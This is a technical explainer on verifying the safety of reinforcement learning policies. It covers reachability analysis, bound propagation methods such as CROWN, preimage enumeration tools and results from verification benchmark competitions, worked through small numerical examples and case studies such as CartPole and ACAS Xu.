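# Verifying the safety of reinforcement learning policies: earlier methods and approximated state transitions

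## What it means to verify a reinforcement learning policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. After each action, the environment changes and returns a numerical reward, and training adjusts the program's behaviour to maximise the total reward. Engineers have applied the method to robots, driving and medical treatment plans. A high total reward describes performance on average, but people who share a road or a factory floor with the program usually want to know whether it can ever do a particular harmful thing. Verification tries to answer that question mathematically. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) describes verification methods as techniques that either guarantee a property over an infinite set of inputs or find a counterexample.

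### States, actions and the closed loop

A state, s, is a list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's position, speed and heading. An action, a, is something the program can do in that state. The policy, π, is the rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy maps each state to a single action, while a stochastic policy maps each state to a probability for every action and samples one using those probabilities. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a neural network.

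The environment's transition function f, also known as the dynamics, gives the next state from the current state and action: s′ = f(s, a). If the environment is random, f gives a probability distribution over next states.

A policy and its environment form a closed loop, in which each action changes the state and the new state determines the next action. Cruise control is a closed loop if it adjusts the accelerator to hold the car's speed despite hills and wind, and an open loop if it keeps the accelerator in a fixed position.

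A system whose state is a single number is enough to show the pieces. Let the next state be s′ = s + u, where u is the action, and let the policy be u = −0.5s, which always pushes the state halfway back towards zero. A neural network can represent this policy exactly with two neurons of the common ReLU type, which output max(0, x) for an input x:

π(s) = −0.5 · max(0, s) + 0.5 · max(0, −s)

Only the left-hand neuron is active when s is positive, and only the right-hand one when s is negative. In both cases the sum is −0.5s. Suppose the system can start anywhere in the interval [−1, 1] and harm occurs if |s| ever exceeds 1.2.

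### The safety question

Three more ingredients turn this into a question with a definite answer: a starting set S₀, an unsafe set U that the system must never enter, and a horizon K, the number of steps over which the claim should hold. The question is then whether any trajectory that begins in S₀ enters U within K steps. The system is safe if

for every s₀ in S₀ and every t from 0 to K, sₜ is not in U.

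*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses the same question over unlimited time, because training runs for finite periods and a deployed policy may run much longer.

There are infinitely many starting states in an interval, so nobody can check trajectories one at a time. It helps to follow whole sets. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, define the reachable set step by step for a deterministic policy and deterministic transitions:

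R₀ = S₀, and Rₜ₊₁ = { f(s, π(s)) : s in Rₜ }.

Rₜ holds every state the closed loop can be in after t steps, and the system is safe exactly when none of the sets R₀ to R_K overlaps U. In the one-number example, the closed loop is s′ = s − 0.5s = 0.5s, so the reachable set halves at each step, from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] to [−0.25, 0.25]. It never reaches 1.2, so the policy is safe for every horizon. No such one-line calculation exists for a real policy network, which has thousands of neurons or more.

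When outcomes are random, some very unlucky sequence of events may lead to harm under almost any policy, so the useful question is how likely harm is. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) studies a stochastic policy in an environment with deterministic transitions. It requires that the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps be at most some threshold p from every starting state. For a state s, this probability, Pₖ(s), can be computed recursively. It is 1 if s is a failure state and 0 if s is not a failure state and k = 0. Otherwise it is the average of Pₖ₋₁(s′) over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities.

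*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) considers a deterministic policy in an environment that may be random, with a starting state drawn from a probability distribution. It requires the whole trajectory to stay safe with probability at least 1 − ζ, where ζ is the tolerated risk.

The choice between these two forms can change the verdict. Suppose the policy in the example has a fault: with probability 0.1 it applies the action with the wrong sign, u = +0.5s, so the state grows by half. Over a single step, only starts with |s| above 0.8 can cross 1.2, each with probability 0.1, so the worst-case failure probability is 0.1. If the start is uniformly random over [−1, 1], one start in five is in that range, and the average failure probability is 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.05, the policy passes on average but fails in the worst case.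 The right form depends on whether anyone can vouch for the distribution of starting states, and on whether the people near an unlucky start would accept a guarantee that holds only on average.

### Why test runs cannot settle it

The obvious alternative to verification is to run the policy many times and count the failures. In the manuscript *EWD268*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that testing an ordinary program can reveal bugs but can't show that there are none, because the program has far too many possible inputs to try them all, and a policy with continuous states has infinitely many.

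How much this matters in practice depends on how rare the failures are. König and colleagues examined six policies with near-perfect scores on CartPole, a standard test problem. The policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright, and fails if the pole tilts more than about 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track. The six policies were decision trees, which choose an action through a series of threshold tests on the state, rather than neural networks. None passed verification for 200 steps. For one of them, the researchers sampled 100 million starting states and found 12 that led to a real failure. At that rate, a test of 1,000 episodes has roughly one chance in 8,000 of containing even one failure, and a tester would need about 25 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one. The average score doesn't help either. Every safe step in CartPole earns reward, so failing early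 lowers an episode's score, but failures this rare barely change the average.

A more serious example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones that issues turn advisories. Its designers compressed an early version's very large lookup table into 45 small neural networks. The table came from dynamic programming, which computes a good policy from a known model, rather than from reinforcement learning, but the closed loop has the same structure. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) searched backwards from collision states and found, usually in under a minute, starting positions from which the networks steer the aircraft into a near collision. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight.

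They then checked how well random simulation would have found unsafe runs, using a hundred batches of 1.5 million runs each. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 unsafe runs on average. With the aircraft closing vertically as well, the average was 0.07, or about seven unsafe runs in 150 million, so more than ninety of the batches must have contained none. The simulations also missed collisions at high speed. The drone never flew faster than 343 feet per second in those few unsafe runs, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

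Simulation is still a good way to find failures, and a single real failure shows that the policy is unsafe. Simulated runs without failures are little evidence that it is safe. Checking a model built from recorded runs has the same limitation, because the recordings may have missed transitions that lead to failure. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (2025) therefore describes a method that checks such a model and keeps searching for failures even when the check finds none.

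### Why safe decisions do not add up to a safe trajectory

Much of the research on neural network verification concerns one decision at a time. A typical property of ACAS Xu is that the network commands a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network verifier, a program that proves such statements about a network's outputs for a whole region of inputs, can often prove this without any model of how aircraft move. The proof doesn't show whether the turn comes early enough or what the network will command a few seconds later. In one of Bak and Tran's collisions, the intruder starts behind the drone and the drone is already moving clear of the intruder's path, but the networks turn it back into that path.

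The one-number system shows the gap more simply. The policies u = −0.5s and u = −2.5s both have the property "the action always points towards zero". With the second policy, the closed loop is s′ = −1.5s, so a start at 1 moves to −1.5, outside the safe range, after one step. The system is unsafe even though every action has the right sign. This can't be detected from the policy alone, because it depends on how far the environment moves in response.

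An unsafe policy can also pass verification if the horizon is too short. If the starting set shrinks to [−0.1, 0.1], the overshooting policy stays within bounds for six steps and breaks them on the seventh. All six CartPole policies that König and colleagues examined were provably safe for ten steps, including the one with 12 known failures.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise verification, which examines a single evaluation of the policy, from multi-step verification, which examines trajectories. It notes that a policy can be robust to small disturbances at every step and still fail over a long run as small errors compound.

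Multi-step verification takes much more computation than checking a single decision. Landers and Doryab explain that checking t successive decisions of a network with n neurons amounts to checking one network with t · n neurons. Each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, so the worst-case number of combinations grows from 2ⁿ to 2^(t·n). The two-neuron policy has at most 4 combinations for one decision and about a million for ten, although most of them cannot occur.

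### Proofs, probability bounds and failure rates

Because exact reachable sets are rarely computable, most verifiers use an over-approximation, which is a simpler set, such as a box, that contains every state the system can reach and perhaps some it cannot. If the box does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does the true reachable set, which proves safety. In the example, the true reachable set after one step is [−0.5, 0.5]. A verifier that computes the looser box [−0.7, 0.7] can still prove that step safe, but one that computes [−1.3, 1.3] cannot, because that box extends past 1.2, even though the real system never goes there.

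A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict and can prove every property that is true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that refuses to certify anything is sound. Verifiers that over-approximate are typically sound but incomplete, so a "safe" verdict is a proof, while an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm. König and colleagues measured the effect of over-approximation on CartPole. At each step, their boxes were wider than necessary by a median of at most 0.02% of the true width, but the excess builds up over many steps. When they split the starting region that led to a policy's first alarm into 16 smaller boxes, the alarm at that step disappeared in 16 of 21 cases.

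A proof in this sense covers every trajectory from the starting set up to the horizon. A probability bound allows some trajectories to fail but limits the probability of failure. The bound can be a theorem, as in the work of Bacci and Parker, who calculate an upper limit from a known environment and policy. It can also rest on samples, as in the work of Ma and colleagues, who learn an approximate model of unknown transitions and estimate its error from recorded data. Their guarantee therefore depends on the data being representative, which cannot be checked by any calculation on the policy.

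An empirical failure rate is weaker than either, since it describes only the runs that were carried out. Statistics can turn it into a bound. If 1,000 independent runs contain no failure, the failure probability is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided that starting states in deployment follow the same distribution as in the test. For the CartPole policy with 12 known failures, that bound is about 25,000 times higher than the failure rate found in the larger sample, and it shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of failure-free runs.

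Researchers disagree about how much certainty to demand. König and colleagues argue that no probabilistic guarantee is good enough for deployment in a safety-critical setting. Ma and colleagues consider perfect safety impractical when the dynamics are unknown, and aim for safety with high probability instead. The first position is easier to hold when the equations of motion are available, as they are for CartPole. König and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs need these equations. Without them, a valid proof may apply only to a model that differs from the real system.

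### What a verifier needs

To prove anything about a closed loop, a verifier needs the policy, a specification and the transitions. The policy is normally easy to obtain, since whoever trained the network has its weights. If the weights change at all, even through a brief round of further training, the proof no longer applies.

The specification defines what counts as safe: the starting set, the unsafe set, the horizon and, where chance plays a role, the tolerated probability. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure as any violation of the specification, so harm outside the specification does not count as a failure. For instance, Bak and Tran check for collisions once per second, so their analysis would miss two aircraft that passed too close between checks unless the sets were enlarged to allow for it.

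The transitions are the hardest to supply. Reinforcement learning is attractive partly because the program learns from experience, so nobody has to write down how the environment behaves. A verifier does need that description, because it has to reason about states that no training run visited. Earlier techniques required a known transition function and a deterministic policy, and a real environment may not come with either. *RAVE*, a more recent approach, addresses this difficulty.

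## Checking a single decision of the policy network

The most mature verification tools are network verifiers that check one decision at a time, without a model of the environment. They take a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs Y, and determine whether any input in X makes the network produce an output in Y.

In an example from the survey by Marzari and colleagues, a robot steers by lidar, a laser distance sensor, and can move forward, left or right. X contains the reading the robot gets when an obstacle is straight ahead, plus every reading that differs from it by no more than a small sensor error. Y contains every output in which "forward" has the highest score. If no reading in X leads to an output in Y, sensor noise within those limits can't make the policy steer the robot toward the obstacle.

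### Exact solving

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use a network small enough to bound by hand. Its inputs are x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3], and it has four ReLU neurons and one output, y:

a = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂)
b = max(0, −3x₁ + 4x₂)
p = max(0, 4a − 2b)
q = max(0, 2a + b)
y = −2p + q

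Suppose that y is a steering command and that any command below −40 is unsafe.

An exact verifier splits each ReLU into two cases. An active neuron passes its input on unchanged, and an inactive one outputs zero. Once every neuron has a fixed case, the network is a linear function, and finding its smallest output is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Here q never needs splitting, because 2a + b is never negative. The other three neurons give eight combinations, three of which are impossible (p cannot be active when a is zero, for instance). When a is active and b is not, y = −6a. In that case a is at most 5.5, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.5, so y is at least −33. None of the other four cases goes lower, so the network is safe.

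Two kinds of general-purpose solver automate this search. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes each neuron as a pair of logical conditions, "if t > 0 then r = t" and "if t ≤ 0 then r = 0", where t is the neuron's input and r its output. It then searches for a network input that meets all the conditions and produces an unsafe output. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver uses a variable d for each neuron, which must be 0 or 1. If t lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the inequalities r ≥ 0, r ≥ t, r ≤ u·d and r ≤ t − l·(1 − d) force r to equal max(0, t). Either solver returns an input that produces an unsafe output, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it, or proves that no such input exists.

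Checking a single decision exactly is difficult because of the number of possible cases. The CartPole policies in common benchmarks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, so one decision has up to 2¹²⁸ cases, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Solvers rule out most of them in groups, but Landers and Doryab note that exact verification is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

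### Bounding the output

Interval bound propagation avoids the cases by pushing a range of values through the network, layer by layer:

Since 2x₁ + x₂ lies in [−5, 7], a lies in [0, 7], and since −3x₁ + 4x₂ lies in [−10, 18], b lies in [0, 18]. Then 4a − 2b lies in [−36, 28], so p lies in [0, 28], and 2a + b lies in [0, 32], so q does too. Therefore y lies in [−56, 32].

The true range of y is about [−33, 18.9]. The interval result is correct but too loose to rule out commands below −40. Its lower end combines p = 28 with q = 0, but p reaches 28 only when a = 7, and q is then at least 14. Interval analysis misses this connection because it bounds each neuron separately.

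Linear relaxation keeps some of these connections by bounding each neuron with straight lines. If a ReLU's input t ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, its output is never above the line u(t − l)/(u − l) and never below αt, for any slope α between 0 and 1. The verifier works backwards from the output and replaces each neuron with whichever line keeps the bound valid. Since p enters y with a negative sign, a lower bound on y needs the upper line for p, which is 0.4375(4a − 2b) + 15.75. Substituting it gives

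y ≥ −1.5a + 2.75b − 31.5.

The upper line for a and the simplest lower line for b, b ≥ 0, then give

y ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875,

which is smallest at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, where it equals −42. This is the method known as CROWN. A refinement, α-CROWN, also searches for the best slope α. In this network a slope of about 0.08 for b raises the bound to −40.7, which still falls just short.

Whichever method produces the bounds, the standard test is the same as for reachable sets. The input region X is safe if the over-approximated output set R does not overlap the unsafe set Y. If R lies entirely inside Y, every input in X is unsafe, and otherwise the result is undecided. The formal definition in the survey by Marzari and colleagues is different. Only an R that lies inside Y counts as a violation, so a region with just a few unsafe inputs would pass. The survey's lidar example also writes Y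 as the condition for a safe output, although the definitions use Y for unsafe ones.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds leave a region undecided, the verifier can split the problem and bound each part again. It may halve the range of an input or treat a neuron's active and inactive cases separately. It continues until it has proved every part safe or found a real counterexample.

In the small network, one split on p is enough. If p is inactive, y equals q, which is never negative. If p is active, y is exactly −6a + 5b. With the same upper line for a and a slope of 0.175 for b, the bound becomes y ≥ −9.625x₁ − 17.5, which is never below −36.75. Since y stays above −40 in both cases, the network is safe, and the proof needs two cases instead of five. Larger networks may need very many splits, and the number of cases still grows exponentially in the worst case.

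The best-known tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN. It tunes the slopes α and uses multipliers β to carry the consequences of a split to the rest of the network. In the branch where p is active, for example, 4a − 2b cannot be negative, which rules out many inputs that the calculation above still allowed. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues), which presents a method that is now part of the tool, reports that α,β-CROWN won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year from 2021 to 2025. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks and had to fix their tools' settings before seeing the final test problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, the organisers again ran every tool on standard hardware (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues,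 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares such tools on ACAS Xu and on reinforcement learning policies with discrete actions, checking whether sensor noise can change the chosen action. Many tools take about the same time on ACAS Xu. On the policies, tools based on bound propagation outperform exact solvers as the number of properties grows.

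### Finding every unsafe input

Enumeration, also known as preimage analysis, computes the whole set of inputs in X whose output lies in Y. It can therefore distinguish a policy that errs in a tiny part of the input region from one that errs almost everywhere, even though both fail the check.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact method for counting unsafe inputs, which can use any exact yes-or-no verifier. The verifier first looks for an unsafe input in a region. If it finds none, the region is safe. Otherwise, it looks for a safe input, and if it finds none, the whole region is unsafe. If the region contains both, the method cuts it in half and repeats the process on each half. The paper's example is a network with two inputs on a grid of 10,201 points, of which 8,951 (87.7%) are unsafe.

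The same paper shows why this becomes so hard to compute. The NP-hardness proof for ordinary verification translates logical formulas into networks, so that a formula has a satisfying assignment of true and false values exactly when its network has an unsafe input. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues show that each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one unsafe input. Counting unsafe inputs is therefore as hard as counting satisfying assignments, the standard example of a #P-complete problem. #P is the class of counting problems that correspond to the yes-or-no problems in NP, and a fast method for counting would also answer the yes-or-no version. A complete list of unsafe inputs can simply be counted, so exact enumeration is at least as hard as counting, which makes it #P-hard.

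Some sound tools describe only part of the set of inputs that have a chosen property. *PREMAP* (2024) uses linear bounds to build regions in which every input provably has the property, and stops when they cover a target share of all such inputs. In one CartPole test, α,β-CROWN took 6.9 seconds to report that a property did not hold throughout a region, while PREMAP took 3.6 seconds to describe 94.9% of the inputs for which it did hold.

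### Giving up certainty for speed

Sampling is much faster than proof and gives a statistical guarantee. If less than a fraction R of a box has some property, the probability that n random points from the box all have it is less than Rⁿ. Drawing n ≥ ln δ / ln R points keeps this probability below δ. With R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, that means 1,379 points. If all of them have the property, the tool can accept the box with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of its volume lacks the property.

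PT-LiRPA, the method of Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, applies this idea inside the network. It estimates each neuron's range from samples and then computes linear bounds from the estimates. In the small network, interval propagation gave [−36, 28] as the range of 4a − 2b, but the true range is [−36, 22]. Using the true range raises the lower bound on y from −42 to about −34.6, which proves safety without splitting. Samples would come close to the true range but can only underestimate it, so a few inputs may produce values outside the estimated range and violate the bound. On image classifiers, PT-LiRPA certified input disturbances up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods could, with at least 99% confidence.

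Two other tools use samples for enumeration. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced ε-ProVe, which draws 3,500 points from a region. It labels the region safe if all the points are safe and unsafe if all are unsafe. Otherwise, it cuts the region in half. On a small two-input network, exact enumeration took 234 minutes and found 79.1% of the inputs safe, while ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds and returned regions covering 78.5%. For a navigation policy with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe took about a minute to locate safe regions covering 64.7% of the inputs. A million random samples gave an estimate of 67.6% for the safe share in 0.6 seconds, but could not show where the safe regions were.

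*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, a method designed to produce fewer and larger regions. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network on them and trains many shallow decision trees on the results. Each tree divides the input space into boxes. RF-ProVe draws fresh samples from boxes with too few points, then keeps the boxes whose sampled inputs all have the chosen property. Without the fresh samples, the error on LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, rose from 0.3% to 3.54%.

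These guarantees have two weaknesses. RF-ProVe's published algorithm applies the 0.1% risk to each box separately, so with many boxes the chance that at least one exceeds the error limit can be much higher. ε-ProVe allows for this by drawing more samples per region. The second weakness, which affects both tools, is that they limit the share of a region's volume that is wrong, but a policy doesn't visit states uniformly. If it spends much of its time in that 0.5%, its failure rate will be far above 0.5%.

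### Benchmark results

The enumeration results in the survey by Marzari and colleagues come from the RF-ProVe experiments. VCAS is a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and its results are averages over its set of networks. In Dubin's rejoin, an aircraft has to join another in formation. The target coverage was 90% for VCAS and Dubin's rejoin and 75% for CartPole and LunarLander. RF-ProVe's figures are averages of three runs.

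| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.37 s |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
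| LunarLander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.42 s |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656.47 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260.23 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The exact method could not handle the three larger tasks. On Dubin's rejoin, only RF-ProVe reached the target, while ε-ProVe ran into memory problems. ε-ProVe was faster than RF-ProVe on CartPole and LunarLander, but RF-ProVe described the result with far fewer regions.

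The survey describes the coverage column as the share of unsafe inputs found, but the experiments enumerate the inputs for which a chosen action, such as pushing the cart left, ranks first. That action is often the right one. If it were unsafe, 75% coverage would miss a quarter of the dangerous inputs. Blocking every unsafe decision requires an over-approximation, which includes all unsafe inputs and some harmless ones.

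Over-approximations can also be much faster to compute. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska, 2025) improved PREMAP. On Dubin's rejoin, the improved version took 2.1 seconds to find an over-approximation about 24% larger than the true set. After ten minutes, the regions it had proved to lie inside the true set covered only 46.5% of that set.

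Sound methods have also narrowed the gap on the easiest task. The improved version covered 96% of the VCAS set in 0.8 seconds with no error, although on different hardware. Results also depend heavily on how a tool splits the problem. On a narrower version of Dubin's rejoin, the original PREMAP reached 75% coverage in about three minutes by splitting inputs, but covered nothing in ten minutes when Björklund and colleagues ran it with neuron splitting.

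### What happens after the decision

All these methods require someone to specify in advance which outputs are unsafe in which states. This is easy when an obstacle is straight ahead, but much harder on CartPole, because the safety of a push to the left depends on how the pole and cart move over the following steps. Even a complete and exact list of the states in which the network pushes left doesn't show which of those pushes are safe.

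An unsafe decision can also be a false alarm for the system as a whole, if the policy never reaches the state where it would make that decision. Conversely, every decision can pass its check and the sequence can still fail, as with the overshooting policy u = −2.5s. Marzari, in *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, shows a navigation robot that usually reaches its target but, from one configuration, alternates between the same moves forever, though no single move in such a loop needs to be dangerous.

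## Following the reachable states when the transitions are known

If someone can write down the transition function, a verifier can work out what happens after a decision by following the whole set of reachable states from step to step. The simplest version uses boxes:

1. Take a box that contains every state the system could be in, and use a network verifier to bound the actions the policy could choose there.
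2. Put the states and actions through the transition function, and draw a new box around every possible result.
3. Compare the new box with the unsafe set. If they overlap, stop without a verdict. Otherwise, repeat from the new box until the horizon.

A run that reaches the horizon proves that the policy is safe up to that point. The first box contains the whole starting set, and if a box contains every state reachable at one step, the next box contains every state reachable at the following step. Proving safety for unlimited time would require an invariant, which is a set that the system can never leave.

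### Why boxes raise false alarms

In the one-number system, s′ = s + u, the state starts in [−1, 1] and the policy is u = −0.5s, so the action lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the two intervals puts the next state in [−1.5, 1.5]. This extends past the limit of 1.2, so the verifier raises an alarm, even though the true reachable set is [−0.5, 0.5]. The value 1.5 comes from combining s = 1 with u = 0.5, but the policy chooses u = 0.5 only when s = −1.

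The error also compounds. Each new box is 1.5 times as wide as the last, while the true set halves in width. After three steps the box has a radius of 3.375 and the true set a radius of 0.125, so the box is 27 times as wide as the true set. After ten steps it is about 59,000 times as wide.

One remedy is to cut the starting interval into pieces and follow each piece separately. A piece with centre c and radius r becomes an interval with centre 0.5c and radius 1.5r. The centre moves correctly, but the radius still grows by half at every step. Four pieces are enough to prove three steps safe, but ten steps take 49. If a state had four numbers that all behaved this way, ten steps would take 49⁴ pieces, or about 5.8 million.

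### Keeping the link between state and action

A better remedy is to bound the action by a function of the state instead of by two fixed numbers. Linear relaxation already produces such bounds. The two-neuron policy network adds −0.5 · max(0, s) and 0.5 · max(0, −s). For s in [−1, 1], max(0, s) is at least s, and max(0, −s) is at most 0.5 − 0.5s. Substituting these lines gives

u ≤ −0.5s + 0.5(0.5 − 0.5s) = 0.25 − 0.75s,

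and therefore

s′ = s + u ≤ 0.25 + 0.25s ≤ 0.5.

The mirror-image calculation gives s′ ≥ −0.5, so the verifier recovers the true set and the false alarm disappears. Repeating the calculation gives the correct radii of 0.25 and 0.125 for the next two steps. As a bound on the action alone, 0.25 − 0.75s is poor because it allows actions up to 1, although the policy never goes above 0.5. It works because the s in the bound mostly cancels with the s in the transition function.

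*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses both approaches in a tool called CLIPPER. By default, CLIPPER draws a new box at each step, which takes little computation. If a check fails, it recomputes the bounds at that step directly in terms of the starting state, which keeps the links between steps that are lost when using boxes.

Boxes also lose the relationships between the state's coordinates. Suppose the starting set is a square in two dimensions and the system rotates it by 45 degrees at every step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. If the verifier replaces the set with such a box at each step, the box is 16 times as wide as the original after eight steps, although the real square has returned to where it started. This is called the wrapping effect, and it matters for vehicles because their direction of motion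 turns with their heading.

### Better shapes than boxes

Reachability tools avoid much of this error by using more flexible shapes, which take more memory and computation.

A zonotope is a set of points of the form

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₘgₘ,

where c is the centre, the g's are fixed directions called generators, and each β can take any value from −1 to 1. A square is a zonotope with two generators. To turn it, a tool only has to turn the generators, so the rotating square causes no wrapping error at all. However, every approximated neuron or curved term in the transition function adds generators. Tools merge some of them to keep the description short, and each merger makes the set a little larger.

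A star set has the same form, but the β's must satisfy linear inequalities, which can be chosen freely. The set can therefore be cut along a plane, with a ReLU neuron active on one side and inactive on the other. The result is exact, but the number of stars can double with each neuron that needs a cut, and finding the range of a star takes linear programming. NNV, an early tool that uses star sets, can switch to an over-approximation to avoid the doubling. NNV still took part in a 2025 tool competition, described in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025).

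A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. The polynomial can describe the current state as a function of the starting state and time, so it also covers the moments between decisions, when a physical system keeps moving. Shen and Chou (2026) explain in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* how a tool finds a valid error interval. The tool picks a candidate interval and puts it through the equations of motion together with the polynomial. If the resulting error fits inside the candidate, the candidate is valid and the tool can tighten it. Otherwise, the tool tries a larger one.

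The number of terms in the polynomial grows quickly with the dimension of the state. A polynomial of degree 4 has up to 15 terms for two variables and up to 1,820 for twelve, and the tool needs one polynomial for each coordinate. Shen and Chou's own tool, DiffReach, keeps only the linear terms and a limited set of quadratic ones. The size of its description of the set therefore grows with the square of the dimension, whereas keeping every quadratic term would make it grow with the cube. They tested DiffReach on systems with up to 72 dimensions.

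Verisig, another early tool, applied these methods to the policy as well, though this does not work for ReLU networks. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), solves the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so Verisig could treat a sigmoid network as another physical system and analyse it with software built for equations of motion.

A polynomial zonotope is a generalized zonotope whose coefficients can be multiplied together. The points (α, α²), for α from −1 to 1, form a curve that a polynomial zonotope represents exactly, while an ordinary zonotope must include some of the area around it. Polynomial transitions cause no error in this representation, because substituting one polynomial into another gives a polynomial. However, tools simplify the result to limit memory use, which does add error.

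### Choosing the polynomial

Sigmoids and many other functions are not polynomials, so tools have to approximate them. Most tools use a Taylor polynomial, which is accurate near the centre of a set and less accurate towards the edges. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, show that this approach can fail completely on wide sets. The sigmoid becomes infinite at the complex number iπ, so its Taylor series around zero converges only for x between −π and π. Outside that range, adding more terms makes the approximation worse.

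They propose Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function across the whole interval. For the sigmoid on [−4, 4], a Taylor polynomial of degree 4 has a maximum error of 0.82, nearly as large as the sigmoid's whole range, and at degree 32 the error is about 700. The Chebyshev errors at the same degrees are 0.031 and about 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

The benefit in a closed loop is much smaller. For systems with non-polynomial transitions or policies, the Chebyshev version at degree 4 could handle starting sets 1.02 to 1.67 times as wide as the Taylor version could. The largest gains came from neural policies with sigmoid and tanh neurons. Xie and Alanwar attribute the modest gains to the set representation, whose own errors limit both versions. The two versions gave identical results for polynomial transitions, and Chebyshev polynomials brought no gain for a ReLU policy.

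Two specifications went from unknown with the Taylor version to proven with the Chebyshev version. In both cases, the Taylor version's sets grew uncontrollably around step 20 of 100, while the Chebyshev version completed all the steps. Both systems were damped oscillators without a neural policy, so the results are better evidence for the mathematics than for progress on reinforcement learning.

### What current tools can prove

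The main shared test is the neural network controller category of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. In 2025, five tools worked on 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the next edition, in which four tools attempted the same 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. One tool, JuliaReach, became notably faster on several benchmarks, but what the tools could prove barely changed.

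The problems are small by modern machine learning standards. No network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and no policy takes more than 12 inputs. Many of the policies learned by imitating another controller. The organisers mention reinforcement learning for only two benchmarks, a docking spacecraft and a navigating robot, but the procedure is the same however a policy was trained.

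CLIPPER, the tool by Akinwande and colleagues, came out after the 2025 competition and extends branch and bound from a single network to the closed loop. It copies the policy and the transition function for every step and joins the copies into one large graph. It bounds neurons linearly in the usual way, and calculates linear bounds for curved terms in the transition function from values on a grid. If the overall bound is too loose, CLIPPER can split a neuron or the range of a state, at the start or at any later step. With a limit of 96 pieces, splitting at later steps as well as at the start made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start.

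Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on nine of the 2025 benchmarks, which gave 12 instances because some benchmarks have several policies. They report that CLIPPER solved 10 instances, CORA 8, immrax 7 and CROWN-Reach 4. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, immrax mainly uses intervals and linear bounds, and CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds for the policy with Taylor models for the transitions.

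Four of the 12 specifications are false in the version of the problem that they used, and those totals count a false specification as "solved" if the tool finished computing the reachable sets. Of the eight specifications that hold, CLIPPER proved six, CORA five, immrax three and CROWN-Reach one.

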